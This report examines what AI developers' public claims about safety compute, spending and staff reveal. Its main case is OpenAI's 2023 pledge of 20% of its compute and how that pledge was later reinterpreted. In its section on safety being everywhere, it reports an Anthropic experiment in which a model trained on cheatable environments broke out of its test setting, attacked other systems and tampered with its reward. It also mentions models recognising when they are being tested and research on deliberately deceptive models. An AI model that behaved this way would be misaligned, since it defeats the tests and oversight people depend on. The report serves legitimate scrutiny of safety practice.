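# AI companies' public statements about their safety spending and staffing, and what they prove

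## What a statement about safety resources has to specify

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies make public claims about their safety investment, meaning the people, computing power and money they devote to keeping their systems safe. These claims matter most when they come from frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their safety work includes research on whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend (alignment), research on how a model works internally (interpretability), tests for dangerous abilities, and software that monitors for misuse.

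Outsiders learn about AI companies' safety spending and staffing mostly from the companies themselves. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) observes that information about AI and its risks has come primarily from AI developers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* starts from the premise that the world cannot see what happens inside AI labs.

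Some statements are pledges to provide resources later. Others give a number of safety staff, a sum of money or a share of compute (computing power, which companies count in chips, chip-hours or operations). Developers also describe their safety effort in system cards, the documents they publish with a model to set out its tests, risks and safeguards.

### Why ordinary accounts leave safety out

A company's accounts sort spending by what the company bought, such as chips, labour or advertising. Safety is a purpose, so spending on it falls under several headings. A safety researcher's salary is a staff cost, while her experiments run on research chips. A program that screens users' requests for misuse adds to the cost of serving customers. To add these items up, an accountant would need a rule for deciding which work counts as safety, and the ordinary headings don't provide one.

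Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the AI industry, broke down the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, into compute for research and development (R&D), compute for inference (running a trained model), staff, and everything else. It used press reports for Anthropic and, for the other two, the detailed financial documents they published when they listed their shares in January 2026.

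| US$ millions | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Inference compute | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900, including "other" | 48 | 72 |
| Other | (in the line above) | 86 | 48 |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* shows that all three companies spent more on compute than on salaries, marketing and everything else combined. Based on the figures in the table, compute's share of spending ranges from 57% at MiniMax to 70% at Anthropic. The table has no category for safety, and safety spending can't be calculated from the categories it does have.

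Epoch called its Anthropic estimates "somewhat speculative". The company later gave higher totals in its draft prospectus, the document it prepared for investors before selling shares to the public: $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure in 2025, out of $12.65 billion in operating expenses. But even the draft gave no figure for safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

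Dividing a company's costs by purpose takes guesswork even when the categories are broad. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* splits OpenAI's stock compensation between running models and R&D. It assumes that 40% went to running models, because inference took 40% of the compute, and describes this as a best guess. Separating safety from the rest of R&D requires a finer division of costs.

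### People, compute and money

A company can describe its safety investment in staff, compute or money, and one can rise while another falls. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for tracking how far AI systems take over AI research, and it lists researcher headcount, the distribution of compute, and the capital share of R&D spending separately. It defines AI R&D to include both safety research and research that makes models more capable, so a figure for "R&D" alone does not show how much goes to safety.

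Safety staff are hard to count because an engineer may spend two days a week on safety tests and three on a product, yet in a headcount she has to be counted as one safety worker or none. Chan and colleagues therefore propose a separate metric for how researchers divide their time. Outsiders seldom get even a safety headcount. When a columnist published in Mint asked the large developers for staff figures, they declined, and Anthropic argued that safety at the company was "not siloed into one function". Total headcount is easier to find. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the commentator thezvi, cites the company's public prospectus for a figure of about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026.

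Compute leaves better records, because a company can log which chips ran which job and for how long. Chips differ in power, so someone has to convert their hours into a common unit before adding them. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest using Nvidia H100 hours. However, the log can't establish the purpose of a job.

A safety budget can include spending on both staff and compute, so adding it to the value of a company's safety compute may count the same chips twice. The three resources can also change in different directions over time. Chan and colleagues expect that automation could lead companies to employ fewer human researchers. A developer that did so might cut its safety staff while its safety compute grew, and could truthfully report either trend.

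### Inputs and results

All three resources are inputs to safety work, and showing that a company's models are safe takes evidence about the models themselves. A large team or a high share of compute is weak evidence of safety, because the method being pursued can fail, and a small team can find an inexpensive method that works. A low share of compute is also weak evidence of neglect. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports Anthropic's caution that safety research usually needs less compute than training large frontier models.

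Inputs such as spending and staffing get attention partly because results are hard to observe. Chan and colleagues note that safety is harder to measure than capability, in part because an AI system may hide its misbehaviour. Anthropic writes in its draft prospectus that a model may recognise that it is being tested, and calls this a "significant limitation" on the company's ability to assess safety. It also told investors that the returns on its safety investment were unclear.

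Estimating how much safety resources reduce risk requires substantial assumptions. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a developer that splits its compute among customers, safety research and capability research. One simulated policy moves compute from customers to safety, most heavily at the start. If development at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, the policy lowers it to 51%; if the chance is 25%, the policy lowers it to 14%. Both results also depend on an assumed relation between safety compute and risk that nobody has measured. Companies that announce safety budgets do not usually specify such a relation.

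### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing to make it and faces no penalty if it is false. When a chief executive tells an interviewer that safety is the company's first priority, that is cheap talk. She may well mean it, but an executive who did not could say the same thing just as easily, so the listener cannot tell the two apart.

A costly signal is an action that is informative because a company without the claimed commitment would be less willing to take it. Suppose a developer finds a problem in a safety test and holds back a finished model for three months while a rival sells a similar product. A company indifferent to safety would try hard to avoid losing those sales. High spending alone is not enough. A developer that buys a billion dollars' worth of chips and mentions safety in the announcement would have bought the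 chips anyway to serve customers.

The penalty for a false statement can depend on where a company publishes it. Dean and Larsen want developers to disclose how they use their compute through a channel that carries penalties for misreporting. They would start with the safety frameworks required by SB 53, California's frontier AI law, and later move to financial disclosures or direct regulation. They list deception by executives and misconduct unknown to the leadership as remaining risks, but argue that a chief executive and board who face liability will want to check the figures themselves before signing.

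### The five parts of a checkable claim

A claim about safety investment can be checked when it states the amount, what work counts as safety, the total the amount is part of, the period it covers, and who can verify it. In a claim about a share, the work counted as safety determines the numerator, and the total is the denominator.

A statement about safety resources has to give the amount as a number with a unit. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus calls safety work "resource-intensive". That phrase fits almost any level of spending, so later discoveries are unlikely to contradict it.

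A company has the most room for judgement in the numerator, which is the work it counts as safety. Dean and Larsen illustrate their proposal with a made-up disclosure in which 64% of compute goes to capabilities R&D, 4% to other R&D and 4% to the classifiers that screen for misuse. A company that counted only the other R&D as safety would report 4%, and one that added the classifiers would report 8%. Some work serves both safety and capabilities, such as a test that exposes a model's weaknesses and so helps engineers make it more capable. Dean and Larsen assign all such work to capabilities, but a developer that assigned it to safety would report a larger figure from the same logs. Dean and Larsen concede that a crisp definition is hard to give.

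An invented example isolates the denominator. A company has 100 units of compute. Sixty units serve customers and 40 go to research. The company closely monitors 10 of the research units, because they run AI agents that could do damage. Its entire safety effort is the software that does the monitoring, which uses 2 further units of the research compute. The company can now truthfully say any of the following:

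- Safety takes 2% of its compute (2 of 100).
- Safety takes 5% of its research compute (2 of 40).
- Safety compute equals 20% of the compute under close monitoring (2 against 10).

The last figure is the monitoring overhead, the extra compute spent on watching a model as a share of the compute being watched. It is useful to an engineer who wants to know how much compute monitoring takes, but it is very weak evidence of the company's priorities. If the company halved both the compute it watched and the compute it used for watching, the overhead would stay at 20% while safety's share of all compute fell from 2% to 1%. A headline that shortened the original claim to "20% for safety" would overstate the 2% share tenfold.

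Real figures also depend on the denominator. Anthropic reported that safety took 6% of its AI R&D compute in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, and 12% of the R&D compute that AI agents directed. Infobae's account of the claim gives an amount, examples of the work that counted (alignment, interpretability and evaluation tests), two denominators and a period. Both totals exclude the compute that serves customers, so neither percentage is a share of all the company's compute.

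The period a statement covers matters because workloads vary. A week in which a company tests a new model before release may be very different from a week in the middle of a training run. Dean and Larsen suggest a disclosure every two weeks that covers the full two weeks, which would make it harder for companies to choose a flattering sample.

Finally, a statement has to specify who can verify it. Under Dean and Larsen's scheme, the company logs every job, sorts them into categories and publishes the totals with its method and an estimated error rate. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it classed as non-capabilities work, and an outside auditor checks the result. Dean and Larsen doubt that this basic version would withstand a company with strong reasons to cheat, but they think further measures could reduce the error to about 6%. If that means 6 percentage points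 of total compute, the error is small compared with a capabilities share of 64% but larger than the entire 4% that other R&D receives in their example. An audit accurate enough to confirm a slowdown might therefore still be too imprecise to confirm a safety budget.

The public also cannot see everything an auditor sees. In 2026, the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) examined internal Anthropic data to estimate how fast the company's development was accelerating. Anthropic redacted much of the report, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. Readers of such a report still have to rely on trust, but they place part of it in the auditor instead of the company.

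### Levels, changes and plans

A company that says it has doubled its safety compute could have gone from 1% to 2% of its total compute or from 20% to 40%. Readers can't tell which unless the company also states where it started. The same is true when a company says it has moved staff or compute from other work to safety.

It also helps to know where the resources came from. In Gan's model, taking compute for safety from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capability research delays them, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up but makes customers wait longer for better models. Two companies could therefore announce the same increase in safety compute but affect the pace of AI development quite differently.

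A fast-growing company can spend more on safety while safety's share of its spending falls. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). A company whose compute spending grew at that rate could double the amount it spent on safety compute, and safety's share of the total would still fall by almost half.

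A statement about the past is true or false when the company makes it, even if no one can check it. A plan is not yet true or false, because a sincere company can later change its mind or run short of chips. Outsiders can judge a plan only after its period ends, so the plan needs an end date. A percentage also needs a date for the total it is taken from. If a company owns 100 units of compute when it promises 20% of them, it has promised 20 units, which will be only 5% of the total if its compute grows to 400. OpenAI's 2023 pledge set such a date by promising 20% of the compute the company had secured by then.

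## Promises of future resources: OpenAI's 20% of compute

OpenAI made its promise on 5 July 2023, when it announced Superalignment, a new research team. The team had four years to find ways of controlling superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. Journalists later spoke to people who knew how much compute the team received, and five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would keep the promise. Outsiders can therefore compare the promise with some evidence of what followed.

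### The wording of the pledge

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) contains two versions of the pledge. In the first paragraph, OpenAI announces the team and says it is "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it adds a purpose and a period, promising "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of superintelligence alignment. Neither version reserves the compute for the team alone.

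Compute mattered so much because OpenAI planned to build an automated researcher about as good at alignment work as a person, and then run it on "vast amounts of compute" to align more powerful systems. A plan like this needs more compute in its later years than at the start.

The pledge specified a share of compute, its purpose, a four-year period and a cutoff date for the total. But OpenAI did not state how much compute it had secured by July 2023, so nobody outside the company could convert 20% into a number of chips. It also set no yearly amounts and named nobody to check delivery. The word "secured" was ambiguous too, since it could cover chips that a company owns, rents or has contracted to receive years later.

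Only some accounts of the pledge kept its qualifications. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) repeated that the share applied to compute secured to date. It also quoted a tweet in which Leike said that "20% of compute is not a small amount", which omits that limit. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #14*, a newsletter from a research nonprofit, described the team as "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute". That phrase implies that the share applied to all of OpenAI's compute, not just what it had secured by 2023, and that the whole share went to one team.

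### What the team received

The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in the same week of May 2024, and the company told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was reassigning them. Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

A few days later, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported for Fortune that the team never got anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023, the total OpenAI had used in its pledge. He had about half a dozen sources who knew the team's work, and all of them confirmed this.

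According to Kahn's sources, OpenAI reassessed its division of compute among teams every quarter, and between these reviews researchers could request extra "flex" compute for new projects. The sources said that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips and routinely rejected its flex requests. They said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

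The team published some research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. One source told Kahn that the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas, and that nobody had given the team a clear way to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year for three years with most of it in the fourth.

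Anonymous sources are hard to assess, and some of these people may have resented the company. They also had reasons to keep quiet. They told Kahn they feared losing their jobs or their vested equity (shares they had already earned). OpenAI's exit agreements allowed the company to take back the equity of former employees who criticised it, although Altman said it had never done so and was changing the paperwork. Only insiders could see how OpenAI divided its chips, so these agreements discouraged the people who could check the pledge from speaking out.

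The sources disagreed about the cause of the shortage. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and then had to take him back. Sutskever, who had voted to fire him, never returned to work at the company, so the team lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its compute. Another source said the problems had been there from the beginning, in which case the fight over Altman cannot be the whole explanation.

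In their 2026 New Yorker investigation, *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?*, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz report that four people who worked on the team or closely with it said its actual resources were between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. thezvi quotes the passage in *OpenAI #16*. Tech Brew also gives the 1–2% figure, but it is summarising the same investigation, so it isn't independent support.

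The team's researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI disputes this, but in the passage thezvi quotes, its denial follows the claim about hardware and does not address the 1–2%. Farrow and Marantz also report that Leike complained to Murati, who told him to stop pressing the point, saying the commitment had never been realistic.

The New Yorker's four sources and Kahn's half-dozen may overlap, so they can't be counted as ten separate witnesses. Leike complained of a shortage under his own name, which supports their claim, but he gave no percentage. The 1–2% figure is a share of the company's compute during the team's ten-month existence, whereas the pledge was for 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by the time it was made. If OpenAI's compute doubled in those ten months, 1–2% of the new total would equal 2–4% of the old one. The age of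 the chips could lower the estimate instead. If the New Yorker's sources were counting chips, and the team's chips were half as fast as the average, its share of the actual computation was half as large. Neither adjustment brings the team near 20%.

Farrow and Marantz write that the promised compute was potentially worth more than a billion dollars. Leike told them that the pledge had been "a pretty effective retention tool". The announcement therefore immediately helped OpenAI keep researchers who cared about safety, while its leaders could still decide not to provide the compute. This makes the announcement closer to cheap talk than to a costly signal, since OpenAI would bear the cost only when it handed over the compute.

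### OpenAI's company-wide reading

OpenAI gave its own account of the pledge in the summer of 2024. In a letter to Altman on 22 July, Brian Schatz and four other senators asked whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research, and what steps it was taking to do so (U.S. Senate, 2024). If not, they asked what percentage safety research received.

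Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reports that he assured lawmakers OpenAI would continue to uphold the promise. Kwon described it as a commitment to devote to AI safety, over a multi-year period, at least 20% of the computing resources the company had secured. He added that OpenAI had always intended it for safety efforts across the company, not for a specific team. Altman posted much the same on X the next day, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*.

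OpenAI answered that it was keeping the commitment, so the senators' request for the actual percentage no longer applied. Neither Kwon's passage on the pledge nor Altman's post included an amount of compute or a schedule.

By this time the pledge existed in several versions:

| Version | 20% of what | For what | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023 | Compute secured to date | Superintelligence alignment | Four years |
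| Center for AI Safety, 2023 | OpenAI's compute | The Superalignment team | None given |
| U.S. Senate, July 2024 | OpenAI's computing resources | Research on AI safety | None given |
| Kwon, July 2024 | Computing resources OpenAI had secured ("at least" 20%) | AI safety across the company | Multi-year |
| Altman, August 2024 | "The computing resources" ("at least" 20%) | Safety efforts across the company | None given |

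The original announcement supports part of OpenAI's later account. OpenAI called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but wrote that it expected "many teams to contribute", from developing new methods to deploying them. Alignment techniques only have an effect when somebody applies them to a model, and other teams trained and released OpenAI's models, so a reader in 2023 could reasonably have expected some of the compute to go to those teams. The senators had also asked about AI safety research in general, so Kwon was answering in their terms.

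OpenAI's announcement promised the 20% for superintelligence alignment. It described the team's work as "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, and on other risks such as misuse, disinformation and bias. Kwon and Altman later contradicted this by describing the commitment as one to safety in general. Under their description, tests and filters for current products also count toward the 20%, so a company that already used a lot of compute on those could meet the commitment without giving any more to superintelligence alignment.

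The account is also less credible because OpenAI did not say earlier that the compute was never meant for one team. It could have said so when Kahn asked for comment in May, but it did not answer. Murati could also have told Leike this. According to the New Yorker, she instead told him that the commitment was unrealistic.

OpenAI's priorities may have shifted after it made the pledge. When Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to Leike in May 2024, they described an approach that, in Kahn's summary, emphasized testing models under development much more than theoretical work about future ones. Counting all safety work towards the pledge fits that approach better than it fits the July 2023 plan.

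The original text is best read as a promise to spend 20% of OpenAI's 2023 compute on superintelligence alignment, whichever team did the work. On that reading, the low share that one team received does not settle whether OpenAI kept its promise, since other teams might have used the rest. OpenAI has the records that would settle it, but did not use them in its replies to the senators and on X. The 20% figure that the company gave in 2026 for monitoring its models is separate from this pledge.

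### How much compute 20% could mean

How much compute OpenAI promised is a separate question from the dispute over who should receive it. A simple example gives a sense of the range of possible amounts, using numbers chosen for easy arithmetic and not as estimates of OpenAI's real compute. Suppose OpenAI used an amount of compute C in the first year, all on chips it had secured when it made the pledge, and its compute then doubled every year. Over four years it would use C + 2C + 4C + 8C, or 15C.

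On the narrowest reading, OpenAI promised a fifth of one year's compute, or 0.2C, spread over the four years in any way it liked. On a more generous reading, it promised a fifth of its July 2023 chips for the whole period, which would provide 0.2C a year, or 0.8C in total. On the widest reading, the one in the headlines, it promised a fifth of all the compute it used over the four years, including on chips it bought later, or 3C.

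The table shows the share of OpenAI's compute that would go to safety each year. It includes two schedules for the narrowest reading. One spreads the compute evenly, and the other leaves most of it to the end, as Kahn's source described.

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of 15C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2C in all, spread evenly | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 0.2C | 1.3% |
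| 0.2C in all, mostly in year 4 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.1% | 0.2C | 1.3% |
| 0.2C every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 0.8C | 5.3% |
| 20% of everything | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 3C | 20% |

The widest reading requires fifteen times as much compute as the narrowest, and faster growth would widen the gap. If compute tripled every year, OpenAI would use 40C over the four years. The narrowest reading would then require only 0.5% of that total, and the widest would require forty times as much. The gap could be smaller if OpenAI had already signed contracts in July 2023 for many of the chips it would receive later. Those chips would count as "secured", so a fifth of the secured compute would be much more than 0.2C.

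In the example with yearly doubling, a team that received a steady 1% of OpenAI's compute for four years would get 0.15C, and one that received 2% would get 0.3C. The amount due on the narrowest reading, 0.2C, lies between them. The reported share of 1–2% is therefore compatible with OpenAI having been on course to deliver what it literally promised. If the team used between 0.01C and 0.02C in the first year, OpenAI could still supply the remainder after the team's end by giving other alignment researchers less than 1.5% of its compute over the next three years. The four years end in July 2027, so on this reading the deadline has not yet passed.

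The team repeatedly asked for more compute and OpenAI's leaders refused, which suggests that the team's low share wasn't simply due to the researchers having little use for more chips. The refusals are also evidence against a plan to deliver most of the compute in the final year. OpenAI could have told the team about such a plan, but Kahn's source said that the team never learned the schedule.

Murati reportedly called the pledge unrealistic, which also suggests that OpenAI's leaders did not understand it in its narrowest sense at the time. In the example above, the narrowest reading takes up only 1.3% of OpenAI's compute over four years. She would have had little reason to call that amount unrealistic, so she was probably thinking of something much larger. This inference relies on a second-hand account of a private conversation.

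The refusals are limited evidence because a company short of chips turns down requests from many teams, and Kahn does not report how often OpenAI refused other teams. The refusals also don't show how much compute other teams used for superintelligence alignment. There is strong evidence that OpenAI did not give the Superalignment team the compute that its members and much of the public expected, and the team no longer existed after May 2024. It is unknown whether OpenAI has broken the narrowest version of its promise.

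### The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion

OpenAI's later pledges are in dollars, so their size doesn't depend on an unstated total. The largest followed the company's conversion in October 2025, when the nonprofit that had controlled OpenAI was renamed the OpenAI Foundation and became a shareholder with a 26% stake. OpenAI announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that the Foundation would start with a $25 billion commitment across two areas. One is health and curing diseases. The other is "technical solutions to AI resilience", which OpenAI compares to the cybersecurity industry that developed to protect power grids, hospitals and banks on the internet.

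The health spending is not work on making AI systems safe. The resilience spending might include some, such as research on controlling models, but OpenAI's comparison suggests that much of it would help society cope with AI that others have built or misused. OpenAI gave one sum for both areas, so resilience could get a small part of the $25 billion or most of it.

The money also comes from the Foundation rather than the company. The Foundation pays using the value of its shares in OpenAI, which OpenAI points out grows with the company's success. Its grants therefore don't appear among OpenAI's costs and don't measure the company's own safety investment. However, according to the New Yorker passages in thezvi's account, all but one of the Foundation's board members also sit on the company's board.

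In March 2026 OpenAI announced that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience, and community programmes. This would include early investments towards the $25 billion commitment. Fortune (2026) reports that the Foundation also wanted to reduce AI's effects on mental health, especially children's. At $1 billion a year, the Foundation would take 25 years to meet the commitment, even if all of this spending counted towards it.

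The strength of the promise varies between pages. OpenAI wrote that the Foundation "expects" to invest the $1 billion. A later recruitment post by the Foundation called it a "goal", while the Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* calls it a "commitment". If the Foundation spends $700 million by March 2027, it will have missed a commitment, but an organisation can miss a goal or an expectation without breaking its word.

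The same update has one of the few reports of money actually paid. The OpenAI Foundation awarded $40.5 million to 208 community organisations in December 2025 and later announced another $9.5 million for groups that use AI in areas such as health. It has committed a further $50 million to the fund in 2026 as part of the $1 billion. The outside recipients of these grants could confirm that they received the stated amounts. But the Foundation does not list research on the safety of AI models among the grants' purposes.

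### The $1 billion for Daybreak

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI pledged to spend $1 billion of its own funds, mainly to subsidise access to Daybreak, its cybersecurity service, for organisations with small security budgets (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). These include water utilities, electric grid operators, local governments, community banks and open-source projects. The sum also covers training, technical support and partnerships. OpenAI is starting in the United States and aims for recipients to use the full amount within six months.

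Most of this is credit rather than cash. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) explains that the billion can be used only on OpenAI's own products, and OpenAI's *Daybreak* page advertises "$1 billion in Daybreak credits". The cost to OpenAI depends on how many credits people use and how much it costs to serve them. For example, if a dollar of credit took 40 cents' worth of compute to serve, OpenAI would spend $400 million if defenders used all the credits, or $200 million if they used half.

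The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* points out that OpenAI has not said how large a discount the $1bn represents, and without a list price nobody can tell how much the recipients save. The article also suggests that access may not be the main obstacle, since a rural water authority with a better scanner still has the same two engineers to read the results.

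Daybreak may well reduce harm from AI. OpenAI expects attacks that use AI to become far more common, and defenders who fix their systems first will be better protected, whichever company's model an attacker uses. But the credits don't make OpenAI's own models safer, so this report doesn't count them as safety investment. They also bring the company customers. The Next Web notes that the programme installs OpenAI's models inside the systems that run water treatment and regional banking, and that OpenAI announced it while preparing to go public. These commercial benefits make the offer weak evidence of the company's commitment to safety.

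OpenAI has reported some results from similar but much smaller efforts. After attacks on US water systems, it offered states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, access and technical help. OpenAI says participating teams found weaknesses, developed patches and confirmed the fixes while the water systems stayed in operation. For open-source software, OpenAI reports $17 million in credits and direct support, 41 projects under review, 858 issues identified and 263 patches produced. Maintainers had accepted 143 of those patches, which outsiders could in principle look for in the projects' public code.

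The new pledge is easier to test than the 2023 promise because it has a dollar amount and a target date in early March 2027. Much of the evidence will still be in OpenAI's billing records, so outsiders will need the company to publish how many credits defenders used.

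## Statements about how many people work on safety

OpenAI's pledges were about resources it would provide later, whereas a headcount covers staff a company already knows it has. But the large developers declined to give staff figures to the columnist in Mint, who turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm. In March 2026 the columnist published the firm's estimate, which was based on public sources.

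### What Glass.ai counted

Glass.ai identified 373 people who worked full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Anthropic had 119 of them. Together the four companies had an estimated 11,000 or more employees, so by this count safety staff were at most 3.4% of the workforce.

Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people working on aligning AI with human values, keeping AI tools secure, or preventing chatbots from sending users into psychosis. Mint describes the search as deliberately generous. The search included people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws in a company's systems. Bug hunters are usually outsiders, so including them raises the number of safety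 staff but not the number of employees. Including them also seems inconsistent with the description of all 373 as full-time workers.

Other errors lower the count. This method misses engineers who have no public profile, and probably also those who don't list safety work on theirs. The columnist acknowledges that the analysis likely misses relevant staff at each company. Nobody has measured the errors in either direction, so 373 can't be treated as a minimum or a maximum.

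Still, the estimate would have to be very wrong for safety staff to be a large part of these companies. If Glass.ai found only half of them, the true share would be about 7%. For the share to be 20%, the companies would have to employ about 2,200 safety staff, and Glass.ai would have missed five out of every six. An error that large is plausible if safety staff includes everyone whose work has some bearing on safety, but much less plausible if it includes only people who do little else.

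The 3.4% is also a share of all employees, including salespeople, lawyers and accountants. If half of the 11,000 were engineers and researchers, the 373 people would be nearly 7% of the technical staff.

The share of Anthropic's staff who work on safety is uncertain because the company was growing so fast. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* puts its headcount at roughly 2,500 in late 2025, and the company's later prospectus gives about 5,300. Glass.ai's March count of 119 people would be 4.8% of the first figure and 2.2% of the second. Glass.ai made its count between the dates of the two headcounts, so the share it implies for March probably lies between these percentages.

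### How the companies replied

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic told the columnist that the estimates were too low, but again declined to provide their own. xAI didn't respond to the columnist's emails.

OpenAI answered that it had large and growing teams of people working on safety. Fifty people would be a large team for one research project but a small one for a company of several thousand, so "large" could mean almost any number. Google DeepMind answered that safety had always been a top priority, and a spokeswoman added, "We have an extensive team contributing to it across the company." Her statement would be true whether the people on that team worked on safety all week or for an hour a month.

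Anthropic's reply was more informative. The company argued that safety was embedded across all its key teams rather than siloed, and said that the figure of 119 "materially understates" the number of people "whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI". A company can count the people who have a particular day job. To know that 119 was materially too low, someone at Anthropic must have had at least a rough idea of the right number.

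Anthropic did not explain which day jobs count as safety work. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out some of the company's main safety goals, covers security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy. If all four areas count, the total includes staff who protect the company's network and staff who argue for AI legislation. Glass.ai included security work, but the column's examples don't include policy work. Part of the disagreement may therefore be about definitions, but Anthropic gave no number that would show how much.

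### Growth without a starting number

OpenAI also uses the word "growing", which describes a change without giving a starting number, so it could apply to a team of 8 people or 400.

A safety team can also grow more slowly than the company around it. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic had 119 safety staff when it employed 2,500 people. By the time it employed 5,300, it would have needed 252 safety staff to keep the same share. If it had 200, it could truthfully announce that its safety staff had grown by 68%, even though their share of employees had fallen from 4.8% to 3.8%.

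Reorganisations can also increase a company's safety headcount. When a company merges its privacy engineers into the safety department, the department gets bigger but nobody's work changes.

### The case that safety is everywhere

Anthropic claims that its safety work isn't confined to a separate team, and its account of how it trains its models contains good evidence for this.

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and earns a reward when it succeeds. Engineers build environments, which consist of the tasks and the software that scores the model's attempts. If an environment has a flaw, the model can learn to earn the reward by cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that such flaws contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour.

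The company tested this by training a model on 80 real environments where cheating was possible. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it would tamper with its own reward. Several of Anthropic's public models went through the same cybersecurity simulations, and none misbehaved as much.

If Anthropic is right, an engineer who repairs a faulty environment is doing important safety work. In April 2026 the company stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems and asked the people responsible for environments to test and fix them. Many of those people may not describe themselves as safety staff on LinkedIn or elsewhere. Their repairs also make the model more useful, because a model that cheats on a task hasn't completed it. There is no obvious way to divide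 this work between safety and capability.

Sometimes researchers don't know in advance whether a method will make a model safer. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* describes a 2023 meeting at Anthropic about a plan to build a deliberately deceptive model. The researchers wanted to see whether the deception would survive training with human feedback, which developers already used to improve their models. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, suggested that the training might remove it. If so, engineers who used the method to make a chatbot more helpful were also making it less deceptive, but a count of safety staff would not have included them.

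Safety researchers also depend on colleagues to put their methods into use. On its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic describes a research team that would work closely with a broader Safeguards organisation, which builds deployment infrastructure, implements safety mechanisms and maintains user policies. According to the Frontier Safety Roadmap, many of the company's goals require many departments to work together. A separate safety team is easy to count, but it may have little influence on the models a company releases. OpenAI's Superalignment team, for example, was separate and prominent but did not get the compute it requested.

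Headcount is also a poor guide to influence because one employee's work can have a very wide effect. One person was the main author of Claude's constitution, an 84-page document of moral guidelines meant to shape how Anthropic's model behaves with everyone who uses it. The columnist cites the same fact as a sign that safety gets less investment than the company's image suggests.

### Why companies could still give numbers

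These arguments show that there isn't one correct headcount. They don't prevent a company from publishing several. Imagine a company with 1,000 employees. Forty work only on safety, 100 spend half their time on it, and another 200 spend one day a week on it. The company could report any of these figures:

- 40 people work on safety full time.
- The company puts 130 full-time equivalents into safety (40 + 50 + 40).
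- 340 people spend at least a day a week on safety.

The largest figure is more than eight times the smallest, though all three are true. A reader who had all three would also learn how widely the company spreads its safety work, which Anthropic said Glass.ai had missed. The company could produce the first figure with little more than a staff list and a definition, but it would need a survey or time records for the second and third, and those two figures would be rough.

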